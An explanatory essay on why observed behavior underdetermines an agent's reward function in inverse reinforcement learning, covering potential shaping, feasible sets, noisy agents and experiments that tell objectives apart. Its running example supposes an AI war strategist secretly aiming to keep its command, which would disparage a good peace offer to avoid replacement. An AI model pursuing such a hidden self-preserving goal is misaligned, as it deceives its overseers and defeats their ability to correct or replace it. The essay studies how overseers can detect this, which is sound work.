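# Why observed behavior underdetermines an AI agent's true objectives

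## What does it mean to infer an agent's objective from its behavior?

Inferring an agent's objective from its behavior means working backward from what the agent does to what it is trying to bring about. Economists do this with shoppers, and biologists do it with animals. Computer scientists call the formal version inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which an observer watches an agent's choices and tries to recover its reward function. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action, and the agent tries to maximize the total over time. The main difficulty is that the choices usually fit more than one reward function. Two objectives can lead to the same choices in every situation observed so far but to quite different choices in a new one.

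Suppose a government in a long war has an AI system plan its campaigns, and the army has won all thirty campaigns the system has planned. This record fits a strategist that wants victory. It also fits one that wants to stay in command of the army for as long as possible, because this government replaces strategists that lose or dawdle. The two objectives would lead to different advice if the enemy offered a decent peace. A strategist that wants victory would recommend accepting it, while one that wants to keep its command would have a reason to find fault with the terms. The enemy made no such offer during the thirty campaigns, so the wins don't help the country's leaders tell which objective their strategist has.

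### The formal vocabulary

A toy war illustrates the terms. On a map of twelve towns, a strategist commands three columns of troops against one enemy army. Each of these four forces is in one of the towns. A situation (researchers say "state") is one arrangement of the four forces, so there are 12 × 12 × 12 × 12 = 20,736 situations. Each day the strategist picks an action, which is an order to the columns. The dynamics give the probability of each possible next situation, given the current situation and the action. They include the effects of the enemy's habits, the roads and the weather.

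The reward function might give 100 for entering the stronghold, 20 for seizing a supply depot, and nothing for anything else. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one day later counts now, so a reward t days away counts γᵗ times its face value. The strategist tries to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible, where sₜ and aₜ are the situation and the action on day t:

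R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Say a column can reach the stronghold in three days by the hill road or in five by the river road, which passes the depot on day two. At γ = 0.9, the hill road is worth 0.9³ × 100 = 72.9 and the river road is worth 0.9² × 20 + 0.9⁵ × 100 = 75.2, so the column takes the river road. At γ = 0.8, the values are 51.2 and 45.6, so it takes the hill road. A strategist with no interest in depots takes the hill road in both cases. So when an observer sees a column on the hill road, the strategist may be an impatient one that values depots or a patient one that doesn't.

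A policy gives an order for each of the 20,736 situations, including those that never come up. In every situation, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest expected total from there on. Skalse (2025) points out in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that a policy can earn the best possible total without being optimal in this sense, because it may prescribe blunders in situations it never reaches. An AI strategist could fight thirty perfect campaigns and still have terrible plans for a retreat it never had to make. Those plans would not appear in the record, the finite set of decisions and results that somebody saw, which is all the observer has.

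(Skalse also lets the reward depend on the situation that follows the action. While the dynamics stay fixed this changes nothing of substance, since one can average over what might follow. Once the dynamics change, two reward functions that had the same average can come apart.)

### Results, decisions and the complete policy

The leaders' evidence about the strategist's objective could vary widely in quality. At worst, they would know only the results, which here means that the army won all thirty campaigns. A strategist with any objective best served by winning would produce the same results.

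Decisions are more informative, because they show what the strategist passed up. If it sent a column through the hills when the river road was open, then every objective that made the river road strictly better is ruled out, provided the strategist chose well. An observer who doubts that must also infer how well it chooses. But there are few decisions to learn from. Thirty campaigns of twenty days each give 600, which would cover under 3 percent of the 20,736 situations on the toy map even if no situation ever came up twice. A real war has far more situations.

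An agent's complete policy specifies what it would do in every situation. Nobody has this for a real strategic agent, but theorists often make the most generous assumption, that the observer knows it, because if the complete policy fits two objectives equally well, no record of the same agent's behavior under the same dynamics can distinguish them. Two of the three algorithms in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the paper that gave the field its first algorithms, take the entire policy as known. The third works from a finite set of observed trajectories (sequences of situations and actions), described in the abstract as the more realistic case.

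Under good conditions, an observer can infer an agent's policy from its decisions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the simplest method, which is to count how often each situation arises and on what share of those occasions the agent takes each action. The shares converge on the policy as long as every situation keeps recurring. Cao and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the agent gives every action some positive probability and that a path leads from any situation to any other. If a strategist always issues its single best order, many situations may never arise, however long the war lasts.

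### Identifiability

An objective is identifiable from a given kind of evidence if an unlimited amount of that evidence would distinguish it from every other candidate objective. An objective could therefore be identifiable from an agent's complete policy but not from the results the agent produces. Because the definition assumes unlimited evidence, a failure of identifiability differs from ordinary estimation error, which comes from having too little data.

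More data reduces estimation error at a predictable rate. Suppose the strategist randomizes and, in a certain situation, chooses the hill road 60 percent of the time. An observer who has seen the situation ten times will typically misjudge that figure by about 15 percentage points, and one who has seen it a thousand times by about 1.5 points. But more data can't distinguish between two reward functions that would both lead the strategist to choose the hills exactly 60 percent of the time and to act the same way everywhere else. Another million observations would only make the estimate of the 60 percent more precise.

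Statisticians call a quantity "partially identifiable" if even infinite data can only narrow it to a set of possible values, and Skalse names a 2003 book by the economist Charles Manski as a central work on the subject. In IRL, this set is called the "feasible set" and contains all the reward functions consistent with the observed behavior. Cao and colleagues prove that, for the randomizing agents they study, the feasible set has more than one member even when the observer knows the policy perfectly. An observer might try to choose among the members using a prior, a judgment made in advance of how probable each candidate is. In well-behaved statistical problems the data eventually outweigh the prior, but here they never change the relative odds it gave to any two members of the feasible set.

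The leaders have both problems. A thirty-first campaign would reduce their estimation error a little, but if it was much like the first thirty, it would not help them tell whether the strategist wants victory or wants to keep its command.

### Where the question came from

Economists had a static form of the problem by the late 1930s, when Paul Samuelson proposed to build the theory of demand on consumers' observable choices rather than on direct claims about how much satisfaction they get. Skalse notes that this "revealed preference" approach is related to IRL. Control engineers usually start from a cost function (a reward function with the sign reversed) and find the controller that minimizes it. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman studied the inverse task, asking whether, for quadratic costs, someone who observes the optimal controller can recover the coefficients of the cost. Kalaba and Bellman had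 taken up an inverse problem the year before, in *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control* (1963).

In the 1970s economists began to study versions of this problem in which people make decisions over time. Cao and colleagues cite Thomas Sargent's 1978 study of how firms adjust their demand for labor, and they connect this work to Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that when a government changes its policy, people change their decision rules, so a model that merely fits their old decisions will mispredict the new ones. Any reward function that reproduces an agent's old behavior is enough to imitate the agent where it already operates, but Cao and colleagues argue that predicting what it will do after circumstances change may require the specific reward function it has.

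Russell introduced the machine-learning version of this problem in a conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), and he and Ng developed it fully two years later. They characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and found the set large enough that they named "degeneracy" as a key issue for each of their algorithms. To choose among the reward functions that fit, they used a heuristic: pick one that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible, which can be done efficiently with linear programming. But nothing in the behavior shows that the agent's own reward function has the widest margin. That may not matter for training a robot by demonstration. Skalse points out that an imitator can do well even if the preferences it infers are wrong, but someone who wants to understand an agent's motives needs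 to infer them correctly.

### What "true objective" could mean

So far we have assumed that the strategist has a reward function, which an observer tries to find. This is the realist view, in which an objective is something inside the agent that causes its behavior. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, associate it with the belief-desire-intention tradition in the philosophy of action, where a reason for acting is an internal state that produces the act. If realists are right, there is a fact about what the strategist wants, and it might be possible to find it by looking inside the strategist.

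In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid toward a goal square. They trained small classifiers to reconstruct, from the model's internal activations, where it represented the walls, the goal and its own position. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, though some of that agreement must be luck, since there were only four possible moves. An agent that looks indifferent to a goal can therefore be pursuing it with an inaccurate map. But simple interventions on the activations didn't reliably change the model's behavior, so Arghal and colleagues leave open whether the states they decoded cause anything.

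The same experiment shows why objectives are hard to infer from actions, even for a realist, because what an agent does depends on its beliefs as well as its desires. A strategist that halts a column in front of a bridge may not want the town on the other side, or may believe that the bridge is mined. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts this problem with interpreting a dog's behavior. People have a fair idea of what dogs want, so they can infer a dog's beliefs from its actions. With a language model, they are often unsure of both the desires and the beliefs, and have to infer both from its actions.

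The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a different account. Taking what he called the intentional stance means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires, because doing so predicts its behavior well. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, taking the stance carries no commitment about what the system actually is. On this account, the strategist's objective is whichever one best predicts what it does. Matt MacDermott and colleagues have turned the idea into a measure, in which a decision is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming the system is optimizing for that goal helps predict the decision.

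Rajcic and Søgaard go further and hold that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a goal can be described at any level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context. To see whether goals could be detected inside a network, they also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is limited evidence, because many arrangements of weights can do the same job and raw weights are about the hardest place to look. But the argument about levels of detail doesn't depend on this experiment, and it seems right that attributing a goal is at least partly a matter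 of choosing a description. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) cautions that studies of "scheming" by AI systems often attribute beliefs and preferences to a model that go beyond what the researchers observed.

The leaders' problem remains even on the interpretive reading, which holds that there is no hidden fact to be wrong about. "Wants victory" and "wants to keep its command" have predicted the strategist's conduct equally well for thirty campaigns, but they make opposite predictions about a peace offer. Rajcic and Søgaard's valid interpretations are validated by checking them in particular contexts, and the leaders are asking about a context that hasn't happened yet. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) also start from agents that behave as if they had certain goals and beliefs. They assume that the agent acts on some model of the world and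 derive bounds on what it will do in environments where nobody has observed it. Those bounds are a theoretical limit on prediction from behavioral data alone.

The two readings do disagree about objectives that match in every possible situation. For example, doubling every number in the strategist's reward function would not change its best order in any war it could fight. A realist can still ask which set of numbers the strategist actually has, but for Dennett there is no further question. The leaders can side with Dennett here, because they only have to decide whether to keep taking the strategist's advice. Their problem is with rival objectives that match on the record so far but would lead to different orders later.

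## How many objectives fit a record of optimal decisions?

Suppose the strategist never makes a mistake, and an observer knows its complete policy, the dynamics of the war and the discount factor. Infinitely many reward functions still fit its behavior. Some express the same objective in different units, but others express quite different objectives. Even more reward functions fit a real record, because it covers only the situations that came up.

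### The Ng and Russell condition

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell let the reward depend only on the situation, so a reward function is a list of numbers, R, with one entry per situation. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition that Ng and Russell derived. A policy is optimal if and only if the following holds for every action a:

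(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Pₐ is a table of the dynamics under action a, with a row for each situation that lists the probability of every possible next situation. P is the same kind of table, but each row assumes the action that the agent's policy prescribes in that situation. I is the identity table, with ones down the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse (I − γP)⁻¹ equals the infinite sum I + γP + γ²P² + …, and each of its rows gives the expected number of days the agent will spend in each situation if it starts in that row's situation, with later days discounted. Multiplying the inverse by R gives V, a list of the expected total from each situation for an agent that keeps to its policy.

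The condition therefore reduces to PV ≥ PₐV, which means that in every situation, the policy must lead somewhere at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would. The current reward drops out because the agent gets it whichever action it picks. The inequality only compares the policy with a single departure, after which the agent follows the policy again. This is enough because, by a standard result in dynamic programming, if no single departure raises the total reward, no series of departures does either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the condition from this result.

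Each pairing of a situation with an alternative action gives one inequality, so 100 situations with five actions each give 400 inequalities on 100 unknown rewards. The inequalities are linear, so if two reward functions satisfy them, any blend of the two does too. If the policy is optimal for a strategist that wants victory and for one that wants to keep its command, it is also optimal for a strategist that wants a mixture of both.

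When the reward can also depend on the action, today's reward no longer cancels out when the agent compares actions. An action's Q-value is the reward for taking it plus γ times the expected value of the next situation. A policy is optimal if it always picks an action with the highest Q-value.

### Rewards that fit any behavior

Constant rewards always satisfy the condition. Suppose every situation gives a reward of 1 per day. At γ = 0.9, each situation then has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, whatever the agent does. PV and PₐV are averages of these values, so both equal 10 and their difference is zero for every action in every situation. The difference is also zero for any other constant reward, including zero, so any behavior is optimal under a constant reward.

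Amin and Singh point out that an indifferent agent may act in any way, including exactly like an agent that wants something. An algorithm that always recognized indifferent agents would therefore misjudge some agents that do want something. Amin and Singh's definition of success accepts any answer when the true reward is constant.

An observer can rule out constant rewards by assuming that the strategist strictly preferred each of its orders to the alternatives. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the observed policy is the only optimal one if every alternative action has a strictly lower Q-value. But this assumption does not rule out a reward for doing exactly what the agent did. A footnote in *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) gives the simplest version, which is 0 for the action the expert took and −1 for any other. Following the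 expert's policy then earns a total of zero, the highest possible, and every departure lowers the total. A reward of this kind can be constructed to fit any behavior in any world.

(Cao and colleagues describe a variant that pays some positive amount for the observed action and nothing for the others. They let the amount vary freely between situations, and that doesn't always work. Say a strategist holds its position today, and the scheme pays 0.1 for holding but 1 for the order it would give tomorrow if it attacked. It would then do better to attack, because 0.9 × 1 is more than 0.1.)

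### Rescaling and potential shaping

Adding 7 to every day's reward forever, or doubling every reward, makes no difference to a perfectly rational agent. Amin and Singh treat both changes as a choice of units, so they count (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) as the same reward function. They rescale every non-constant reward function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) instead uses rewards that are non-negative and add up to 1. Either convention removes duplicates, but a whole region of reward functions usually still fits the record.

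A less obvious change moves reward between earlier and later steps. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, assign each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. They then change the reward for every move from a situation s to a situation s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potentials can be any numbers, except that they must be zero wherever the process ends. Over a sequence of moves, the added terms cancel in pairs. On the first move the agent gains γΦ(s₁), and on the second it loses Φ(s₁), which is worth γΦ(s₁) when discounted back to the first. Every later potential cancels in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation. Every plan from that situation loses this same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Klassen (2016), in slides of the same title, adds that this is true of any policy, so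 shaping also preserves the order of plans that aren't optimal.

Without the subtraction, a bonus can change the agent's behavior. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who trained an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 meters, because it received a bonus on one half of each lap and no penalty on the other. With potentials, riding away from the goal would have canceled the bonus for riding toward it.

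### A war with two decisions

A much smaller example of a war makes the arithmetic easy. The strategist begins in a situation called War. Attacking leads to Victory, and holding leads to Stalemate, which is worth 0. At Victory, the strategist either hands command back to the government or keeps it, and then the process ends. The discount factor is 0.9.

| | Objective A | Objective B | Objective C |
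|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for attacking | −0.1 | 8.9 | −0.1 |
| Reward for holding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for handing back command | 1 | −9 | 0 |
| Reward for keeping command | 0 | −10 | 1 |
| Total from attacking | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Better choice at Victory | hand back | hand back | keep |

A strategist with objective A hands back command, since 1 is more than 0. Attacking is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8, so it attacks.

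Objective B is objective A shaped with a potential of 10 on Victory and 0 everywhere else. Attacking gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the potential, which raises its reward from −0.1 to 8.9. Leaving Victory subtracts 10, so the reward is 1 − 10 = −9 for handing back command and 0 − 10 = −10 for keeping it. The strategist still prefers to hand back command, because −9 is better than −10, and attacking is still worth 8.9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.8, even though these rewards make the strategist look as if it loves conquest and dreads peace. The potential adds 9 for attacking and subtracts 10 a day later, and that later loss is discounted to 9, so the two cancel. Strategists with objectives A and B give the same orders in both situations, though they might not if the world changed.

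Adding a constant to every reward is harmless only when the rewards never stop. In the example, if all four rewards in objective A fell by 1, attacking would be worth −1.1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1.1 and holding would be worth −1. The strategist would then hold, to avoid a second day with lower rewards. If the strategist also lost 1 on every day after the process ended, both plans would lose the same total and it would attack as before.

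Shaping can even turn objective A into a reward for doing exactly what the strategist did. If each situation's potential equals its value under A, which is 0.8 for War and 1 for Victory, the reward is −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.8 = 0 for attacking and 1 − 1 = 0 for handing back. It is −0.8 for holding and −1 for keeping. This reward penalizes departures from the policy, like the one in Lazzati and colleagues' footnote, except that the penalties vary in size. Nothing the strategist does in this war could distinguish it from objective A, even though A looks sensible and this reward seems only to restate the behavior.

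Objective C has the same penalty for attacking as A, but gives a reward of 1 for keeping command and 0 for handing it back. Attacking is again worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8, so this strategist also attacks, but it keeps command at Victory. An observer who knew the complete policy could tell C from A, but C fits every record of a strategist with objective A that doesn't include the choice at Victory, even a record of a thousand attacks.

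### All the objectives that fit a perfectly rational agent

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping and rescaling are the only changes that are safe whatever the dynamics. Any other change could alter the best policy in some world. But the observer is watching the agent in one particular world, and there, as Cao and colleagues point out, other reward functions fit as well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe the whole set. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has an equivalent recipe for processes of fixed length and credits the approach to a 2021 paper by Metelli and colleagues. For a process without a fixed end, the recipe is:

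R(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next situation) − penalty(s, a)

To use it, we can choose any value V(s) for each situation. The penalty must be zero for the policy's action and can be zero or any positive number for each of the others. Each action's Q-value then equals V(s) minus its penalty, so no action has a higher Q-value than the policy's.

With 100 situations and five actions, a reward function consists of 500 numbers. The recipe lets us choose 100 values and 400 penalties, also 500 numbers, and requires only that the penalties not be negative. So an observer who knows a perfectly rational agent's complete policy knows which action ranks first in each situation, but not by how much, and can't determine the reward for any action.

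Objectives A and B have the same penalties, 0.8 for holding and 1 for keeping command, and differ only in the value of Victory. If the penalty for keeping command rose from 1 to 1,000, the strategist would give the same orders, so an observer couldn't tell that it had a far stronger preference for handing command back rather than a mild one. The set of objectives that fit the record grows again if the observer allows the agent to fall short of its best total by up to some margin, a case that *Reward Compatibility* (2025) covers with a separate definition.

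### Agents that choose noisily

An agent that sometimes takes inferior actions reveals more about its objective than one that always acts optimally, because it takes the worst actions least often. Cao and colleagues study an agent that maximizes its expected total reward plus a bonus for varied choices. The bonus is λ times the entropy of its choices, which measures how evenly it spreads them over the available actions. The agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's Q-value, including future bonuses. It chooses almost at random when λ is large and approaches perfect rationality as λ approaches zero.

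Cao and colleagues prove that even the complete policy of such an agent leaves one number free for every situation. Take any list of numbers v, with one entry per situation. Exactly one reward function both produces the observed policy and gives each situation the value v(s):

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next situation)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. The formula resembles the recipe for a perfectly rational agent, with −λ log π(a|s) in place of the penalty. The observer can now calculate the penalties from how often the agent takes each action, instead of making them up, but still chooses the values.

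In the two-decision war with λ = 1, a strategist with objective A attacks 75 percent of the time and, at Victory, hands back command 73 percent of the time. The logarithms of the two probabilities at Victory differ by 1, so the observer learns that the reward for handing back command is exactly 1 higher than the reward for keeping it. To find the rewards themselves, the observer must also assign a value to Victory. A value of 1.31 gives rewards of 1 and 0, as in objective A, and a value of −8.69 gives −9 and −10, as in objective B. A strategist with objective C would also attack 75 percent of the time, but would hand back command only 27 percent of the time.

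With n situations and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The action probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so only k − 1 of them are independent. That gives n × (k − 1) independent probabilities in all, which leaves n numbers free. With 100 situations and five actions, there are 400 independent probabilities and 500 rewards, so 100 numbers stay free. On the twelve-town map, 20,736 numbers would stay free no matter how long anyone watched.

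The values are hard to recover because the agent compares actions within one situation each time it chooses. An action's Q-value combines its immediate reward with the value of what follows, and the observer sees only the choice that results from the sum. A strategist may attack because it likes attacking, as with objective B, or because it likes what it can do afterward, as with objective A.

Economists knew this result first. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, credits it to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar. Kang restates it in terms of shaping, saying that two reward functions give the same noisy policy if and only if they differ by a potential. Economists usually assume that the agent always takes its favorite action but has passing whims that the observer can't see. Cao and colleagues' agent has no whims and randomizes on purpose. Kang proves that, with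 a suitable distribution of whims, the two models predict the same behavior. So behavior also can't show the observer why the agent's choices vary.

Rescaling the rewards does change a noisy agent's behavior. If the rewards in objective A doubled, the strategist would hand back command 88 percent of the time instead of 73. But the observer can infer the scale of the rewards from this behavior only if they know λ, because doubling both λ and the rewards would leave the policy unchanged.

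Economists often remove the free numbers by assuming they know the reward for one action in every situation. In Rust's study of bus engine replacement (1987), the known action is "replace the engine", whose cost is part of the model from the start. Kang calls this assumption a normalization rather than a restriction, since the model can still represent any preferences between actions. That description is fair when the aim is to fit the policy, but the assumption also selects one member of the feasible set, and nothing in the agent's behavior confirms that it is the right one. An observer who assumed that holding and keeping command each have a reward of 0 would infer objective A even if the strategist's real objective were B.

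A cleverer algorithm doesn't solve the problem. In adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, a classifier learns to distinguish an expert's actions from an imitator's. Its score has a reward part and a potential part, which training is meant to separate. Kang shows that, with deterministic dynamics and perfect training, the score matches the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which an observer could have obtained by counting the expert's actions. Extracting a reward from the score also requires that the reward depend only on the situation and that the training data cover a sufficiently connected set of situations. If any of these four conditions fails, the ambiguity from shaping returns.

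### What a finite record leaves open

Real records have gaps, and an observer can fill each gap in several ways. Amin and Singh count a reward function as consistent with a record if it makes at least one completion of the record optimal. Suppose the record covers everything except ten situations, each with two possible orders. Then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies agree with it, and each has its own feasible set of reward functions. An objective fits the record if it belongs to at least one of these sets. The sets overlap, since a reward of zero everywhere belongs to all of them. But the observer can't rule out any of the policies by logic alone, because each is optimal for some reward function, such as one that penalizes every departure from it.

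The number of policies grows very quickly. Thirty campaigns of twenty days on the twelve-town map leave at least 20,136 situations unobserved. Even with only two possible orders in each, the number of policies that agree with the record would have 6,062 digits. (This says nothing about how probable any of them is.)

Repeated observations do little to shrink the number of objectives that fit. If the strategist always gives the same order in the same situation, an observer only needs to see each situation once. Lazzati and colleagues find that the number of expert trajectories an observer needs to learn the orders depends on how rare the rarest situation on the expert's path is, not on how accurately the observer wants to estimate the feasible set.

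They also relax the definition of a fitting reward to suit an incomplete record. The expert's policy must earn the highest possible total reward from the start, but need not be optimal in situations it never reaches. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar result for noisy agents with infinitely many possible situations. The observer can determine such an agent's reward only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes on events that have zero probability under the agent's policy.

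An incomplete record also leaves gaps in what an observer knows about the dynamics. Suppose the strategist always sends its columns by the hill road, and nobody has tried the river road. A patient strategist that values the depot would have taken the river road if it were open. That objective therefore fits only if the road is closed, perhaps by a washed-out bridge, and the observer can't tell whether it is. Lazzati and colleagues prove that an observer can't learn the feasible set from such a record. They replace it with an inner set of rewards that fit however the unseen parts of the world work, and an outer set of rewards that fit under at least one possibility. The depot objective belongs only to the outer set, while a reward that penalizes every departure from the hill road belongs to both.

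The record does place some limits on the rewards in situations that the agent never reached. Skalse and colleagues show that, for perfectly rational agents, those rewards can vary almost freely, as long as no unvisited situation is so rewarding that the agent should have gone there. In the two-decision war, with the cost of attacking and the value of Stalemate as given, if the strategist holds, neither choice at Victory can be worth more than about 0.11, or it would have attacked. If it attacks and the record ends there, the better of the two choices must be worth at least that much. The observer then learns that the strategist expects something worth having at Victory, but not whether that is handing back command or keeping it.

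## Would watching the agent in more situations settle the question?

So far the observer has watched one strategist in one world, but an experimenter can change the situation. A psychologist who wonders whether a mouse runs down a corridor for the cheese or for the dark corner behind it can move the cheese. Likewise, an observer who can't tell objective A from objective C because nobody saw the choice at Victory can put the strategist there and watch what it does. This is the strongest reply to unidentifiability, because theorems show that under the right conditions a modest number of well-chosen experiments recovers the entire reward function, apart from its units.

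### Ambiguity that experiments can remove

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability comes from changes of units and from constant rewards, which no experiment can rule out. Experimental unidentifiability comes from the environment in which the agent was observed, where two substantively different reward functions may have the same best policy.

Their example is an agent on a grid that always takes the shortest route to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y a little and pass through it whenever that adds no steps. An experimenter can move the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent now goes to y, it does like y, and the experimenter also learns something about how much.

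Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviorally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every world with the same situations, whatever the actions, dynamics and discount factor. They prove that this happens only when one function is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other, which amounts to a change of units. So if two objectives differ by more than their units, their optimal policies differ in at least one possible world. Suppose two reward functions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, agree about the best and worst situations, but one gives a third situation 0.4 and the other gives it 0.6. An experimenter can offer the agent a choice between the third situation and a lottery with an even chance of the best or the worst. The lottery is worth 0.5, so an agent that values the third situation at 0.4 takes the lottery, and one that values it at 0.6 chooses the situation.

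(Potential shaping is missing from the list of harmless changes because Amin and Singh let the reward depend only on the situation. A shaping term depends on where the agent goes next, so adding one usually gives a reward outside the class they study.)

On constant rewards, Amin and Singh note that people usually try to explain an agent's behavior only when they already believe the agent wants something.

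### How to choose the next experiment

Suppose the experimenter can decide where every action leads from every situation. Amin and Singh's procedure starts with a knockout tournament. The experimenter sorts the situations into pairs. In each situation, one action keeps the agent where it is and another moves it to the partner situation, so the agent's choice shows a situation it likes at least as much as the other. A single experiment can cover all the pairs, which halves the number of situations still in contention. On the twelve-town map, with its 20,736 situations, it takes 15 experiments to find the best situation and another 15 to find the worst.

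Lotteries then determine the rewards of the remaining situations. In each one, the agent chooses between staying there forever and a lottery that sends it permanently to the best or the worst situation. If it turns down even odds, the situation's reward is at least halfway up the scale, and the experimenter next offers a 75 percent chance of the best. Each round halves the range of possible rewards for every situation at once, so seven rounds narrow each reward to within 1 percent of the distance from worst to best. The whole procedure takes 37 experiments. The number grows with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of situations and ε is the permitted error, so doubling d would add only two experiments.

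This procedure takes more observation than the number of experiments suggests. Each of the 37 experiments rearranges the entire world, and the experimenter must see what the strategist would do throughout it. The thirty campaigns gave the leaders 600 decisions, while this procedure can use up to 37 × 20,736 = 767,232. The experiments also require a war in which each order either freezes the armies in place forever or enters them in a lottery, which nobody can arrange. Amin and Singh themselves think it is unrealistic to assume that an observer can change the agent's world at will.

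They therefore also study an experimenter who has to pick from a fixed list of worlds. For each world, the experimenter works out how much the feasible set is guaranteed to shrink whatever the agent does, then picks the world where this is largest. An experimenter using this greedy rule plans only one experiment ahead but still does nearly as well as with the best possible plan, because experiments have diminishing returns. A given observation can never exclude more reward functions later than it would now. If the best plan guarantees a certain reduction in n experiments, the greedy rule comes within ε of that reduction in n × ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is the volume of the whole space of candidate reward functions.

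Amin and Singh tried an approximate version on simulated mazes of 100 squares, where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. When the observer saw the agent's complete policy in a single maze, the estimate for the worst square was off by more than 5, even with the best choice of maze and settings. After 25 mazes picked greedily, the largest error was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. The greedy method reached about 0.97 after 16 mazes, and the random methods seemed to have stopped improving.

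### Changing the two-decision war

In the two-decision war, attacking always leads to Victory, and strategists with objectives A and B give the same orders, so no amount of watching reveals which objective a strategist has. Suppose an experimenter changes the war so that attacks can only end in Stalemate. Under objective A, attacking is now worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = −0.1 and holding is worth 0, so the strategist holds. Under objective B, attacking is worth 8.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 8.9, so the strategist attacks. The experimenter can now tell the two objectives apart from the strategist's orders.

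A milder change would not have distinguished the two objectives. If attacks reach Victory with probability p and otherwise end in Stalemate, attacking is worth −0.1 + 0.9p under A and 8.9 − 8.1p under B. A strategist with objective B therefore always attacks, and one with objective A attacks whenever p is more than one in nine. An observer could watch wars in which attacks succeed nine times in ten, half the time or one time in five without learning which objective the strategist has. More situations help only if the candidate objectives lead to different actions in some of them, and an observer who hasn't thought of objective B has no particular reason to create a war in which attacking is hopeless.

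These calculations give B a reward of 8.9 for ordering an attack, however the attack turns out. But the shaping formula assigns rewards to moves from one situation to another, and the attack earned 8.9 because it led to Victory, which has a potential of 10. Stalemate has a potential of 0, so an attack that ends there earns −0.1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −0.1. Scored this way, B agrees with A in the changed war and, by Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem, under any other dynamics. Watching a strategist in the original war could not show which version of B the strategist had, because every attack there led to Victory.

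The version that always agrees with A is harmless as long as only the dynamics change. Changing the discount factor could reveal how it differs from A, because its bonus for attacking and its later deduction cancel exactly only when the discount factor is 0.9.

### Recovering the reward from two worlds

A noisy strategist's objective is easier to infer, because a small shift in how often it attacks is informative even when its favorite order stays the same. For example, the noisy strategist with λ = 1 attacks 75 percent of the time in the original war. If attacks reach Victory only half the time, it attacks 62 percent of the time under objective A and 99 percent of the time under objective B, scored by the order.

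The observer can use this shift to calculate the value of Victory. With λ = 1, the log odds of attacking equal the Q-value of attacking minus the Q-value of holding. In that difference, the value of Victory has a weight of 0.9 when attacks always succeed and 0.45 when they succeed half the time. Nothing else in the comparison changes (Stalemate is still worth 0), so the change in the log odds must be 0.45 times the value of Victory. Under objective A, the log odds fall by 0.59, from 1.08 to 0.49, so the value of Victory is 0.59 ÷ 0.45 = 1.31. In the original war, any value fit the behavior equally well, including −8.69. Now the observer can deduce that handing back command has a reward of 1 and keeping it a reward of 0, and that attacking is 0.1 worse than holding. The observer still can't determine a constant added to both orders at War, but no decision depends on it.

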